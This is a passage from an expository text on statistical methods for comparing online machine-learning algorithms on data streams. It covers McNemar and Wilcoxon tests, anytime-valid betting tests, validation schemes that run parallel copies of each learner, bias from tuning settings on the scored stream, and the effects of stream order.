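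Fading also changes the scale of M. A disagreement k steps ago has weight αᵏ in the counts but α²ᵏ in the variance of their difference, so for independent disagreements between equally good learners, M averages 1/(1 + α), about one half, instead of 1. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues kept the threshold at 6.635, which with α = 0.999 gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% at any one moment, not 1%. Multiplying the faded M by 1 + α corrects the scale.

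### Tests that stay valid while someone watches

Repeating a windowed McNemar test along the stream still raises the chance of a false positive. At the 1% level, two equally good learners have a 36% chance of a significant result in at least one of 45 separate windows. The confidence sequences of Choe and Ramdas avoid this problem because they hold at all times simultaneously. Choe and Ramdas used one to compare the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting market gave for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, and found that the Vegas forecasts were better on average.

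Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026), in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, use a related test to decide when a tree should split a branch. It works like a bet on B against A. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each example, stakes a fraction β of it. If Δ is A's loss minus B's loss on that example, the wealth becomes

W ← W · (1 + β · Δ)

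If B never has a lower expected loss than A, no way of choosing the stakes makes a profit on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds even when the stream is dependent and drifting.

In the example with 70 and 40 disagreements, a constant stake of β = 0.1 brings the wealth to 1.1⁷⁰ · 0.9⁴⁰, or about 12. Even the best constant stake, which nobody could know in advance, gives only 63. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 100, so a difference that was significant under McNemar's test at one look is not significant under a test that allows a look at every step. Amoukou and colleagues avoid choosing β by averaging over all possible stakes.

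A wealth above the threshold shows only that B had a lower expected loss at some point, not over the whole stream. A confidence sequence for the average difference compares the learners over the whole stream, but using it in Amoukou and colleagues' trees led to later splits and worse predictions.

### Ten copies of each learner

A difference between two runs may be real without being a difference between two algorithms. In their 2015 paper, Bifet and colleagues tested how often evaluators would confuse the two. They ran ten copies of each learner in parallel and divided the examples among the copies in one of three ways:

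- **Cross-validation.** Each example tests one randomly chosen copy and trains the other nine.
- **Split-validation.** Each example trains one randomly chosen copy and tests the other nine.
- **Bootstrap validation.** Each copy draws a random weight for each example from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. A weight of zero, which comes up 37% of the time, means testing, and any other weight means training with that weight.

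Each scheme also has a prequential version, in which a copy needs no separate test examples because it predicts each training example before training on it.

To measure false alarms, Bifet and colleagues compared two random forests (ensembles of randomised decision trees) that differed only in their random seed. To measure detection, they compared a classifier with a copy in which a filter changed each predicted label with a probability of 5% or 10%. By their formula, this lowers a two-class learner's accuracy from 80% to 76.5% or 73%. They used three real streams (Covertype, electricity and Poker-hand) and ten artificial ones, and did 50 runs at the 5% significance level.

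Besides McNemar's test, they tried two tests that treat each copy, or fold, as one observation. The sign test counts the folds that each learner wins. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test ranks the ten differences in accuracy by size and adds up the ranks separately for the folds that each learner wins. In their worked example, one learner wins eight folds, and its two losses are the smallest differences, 0.01 and 0.02 points. The losses have ranks 1 and 2, and their sum of 3 is below the critical value of 8, so the difference is significant.

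The table gives the share of prequential runs in which each test found a difference, averaged over the streams.

| Pair and test | Bootstrap | Cross-validation | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, McNemar | 77% | 80% | 42% |
| Same algorithm, sign test | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Same algorithm, Wilcoxon | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| 5% of labels changed, McNemar | 88% | 94% | 56% |
| 5% of labels changed, sign test | 77% | 83% | 44% |
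| 5% of labels changed, Wilcoxon | 80% | 84% | 54% |
| 10% of labels changed, McNemar | 90% | 95% | 58% |
| 10% of labels changed, sign test | 82% | 89% | 50% |
| 10% of labels changed, Wilcoxon | 83% | 91% | 59% |

McNemar's test has the highest detection rates for bootstrap and cross-validation, but these mean little because it also finds a difference between identical algorithms in about four runs out of five. Bifet and colleagues attribute this to the test counting individual examples. A stream can have unlimited examples, so even a tiny random difference between two runs becomes significant. On Covertype, which has 581,012 examples, two forests that disagree on 5% of them need an error gap of only 0.06 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The other versions of the experiment fit this explanation, with a false-alarm rate of 42% or 52% when each copy predicted only a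 tenth of the stream and between 66% and 80% when each predicted 37% or more.

McNemar's test may be right in one sense, since one seed can produce a forest that really is slightly better on a given stream. That difference might matter to someone choosing which of two trained systems to deploy, but not to someone recommending an algorithm.

Wilcoxon's test also exceeds its nominal rate of 5%. Bifet and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is dependence between the folds, and call for further study. Under cross-validation, any two copies share eight ninths of their training examples. But shared examples cannot fully explain the excess, because split-validation copies share none and Wilcoxon's false-alarm rate was highest there. Most of the excess came from the five RandomRBF streams, where the rate was 30% to 32%. For the sign test, the critical value alone may explain the excess. In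 the worked example, eight wins out of ten count as significant, but ten tosses of a fair coin give at least eight heads or at least eight tails 11% of the time.

Detection also depends on the stream. With bootstrap or cross-validation, Wilcoxon's test detected the degraded learner in every run on the electricity data, but in only 21% to 49% of runs on SEA. Split-validation does poorly overall because each copy trains on a tenth of the data. Bifet and colleagues recommend Wilcoxon's test with bootstrap validation, which averaged 813 seconds, compared with 1,202 for cross-validation. Haug and colleagues also advise running parallel copies when a study needs statistical significance, and note that hypothesis tests are rather uncommon in research on data streams.

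### Settings tuned on the scored stream

More copies do not help if the researcher has already fitted the learner to the stream. Lee and colleagues searched nine combinations of settings per stream for each conventional learner they compared. Such a search is harmless on other data, but on the scored stream it makes the winner's score too good, partly by luck. With nine equally good settings whose scores vary independently by a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best is about 0.15 points above the average. This effect of luck is small on a long stream. The larger risk is that the chosen settings suit the drifts of this particular stream, such as a memory length that matches the time between its changes. A comparison is also unfair if A's inventors tried fifty settings for A and ran B at its defaults.

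In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) measured how much tuning and testing on the same data inflates results for neural networks that learn new classes of images in stages. For each algorithm, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on one set of classes, then applied the best combination to a different set with the same sequence of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most leading algorithms failed to reproduce their reported performance, and the newest did especially badly. These networks are very different from Hoeffding trees, so the size of the effect may not carry over to classic stream learners, but tuning on the evaluation stream inflates their results through the same mechanism.

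The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes much the same remedy for a single stream as Opoku and Banahene used, tuning on one part and running the learner once over the rest. The drawback is that the tuning part may contain no drift like the drift that comes later. In their survey, Gama and colleagues suggest tuning on some streams and testing on others when many related streams exist, such as the sales of each product in a shop.

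### One order, one stream

A stream with a fixed order also has its drifts in fixed places, and this can decide which learner makes fewer mistakes. In the previous section's example, the concepts came in the order A, B, C, A, B, and the learner that stores its models made 280 extra mistakes, while the one that restarts at every drift made 320. If the same five blocks come in the order A, A, B, B, C, no old concept returns, and the restarting learner makes 160 extra mistakes while the storing learner makes 240.

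Žliobaitė (2011), in *Controlled Permutations for Testing Adaptive Classifiers*, proposes running the comparison on many reordered copies of the stream. Shuffling individual examples would spread every concept evenly across the stream, leaving no drift to adapt to. Her three techniques (time, speed and shape permutation) restrict the reordering so that examples that were close in time stay close. If A beats B on nearly all the copies, the result does not depend on where the drifts happened to occur. According to the survey by Gama and colleagues, the approach suits sudden drifts best.

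But the reordered copies all contain the same examples, so results on them show how sensitive a learner is to order, not to new data. Treating 1,000 permutations as 1,000 independent trials would repeat the mistake made with McNemar's test. Reordering can also destroy structure that a learner could legitimately use, such as the seasonal pattern in the electricity data.

Order can also matter simply because it determines which records are tested. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, arranged the same 1.6 million network records in two orders and tested two attack detectors on the last 15% of each. The ranking of the detectors reversed. The two test sets had only 78,000 of 240,000 records in common, and attacks made up 68% of one and 25% of the other. On the common records, the same detector led in both arrangements,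 so the reversal came from the different test records, not from what the detectors had seen before. The sliding-window error at the end of a stream has the same problem, because the order determines which w records it covers. The cumulative prequential error largely avoids it by covering every record.

The choice of stream can also reverse a ranking. Souza and colleagues compared two drift detectors, DDM and CUSUM, each paired with naive Bayes, on three groups of three real datasets. DDM won on one group, CUSUM on another, and they performed about equally on the third. To claim that one algorithm is generally better, a researcher needs a test that counts each stream as one observation. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) does this for several learners at once with the Friedman test, which compares their ranks across datasets. Awad and Sengar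 used Wilcoxon's test with six streams per comparison. With six streams, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the same learner wins on all six.
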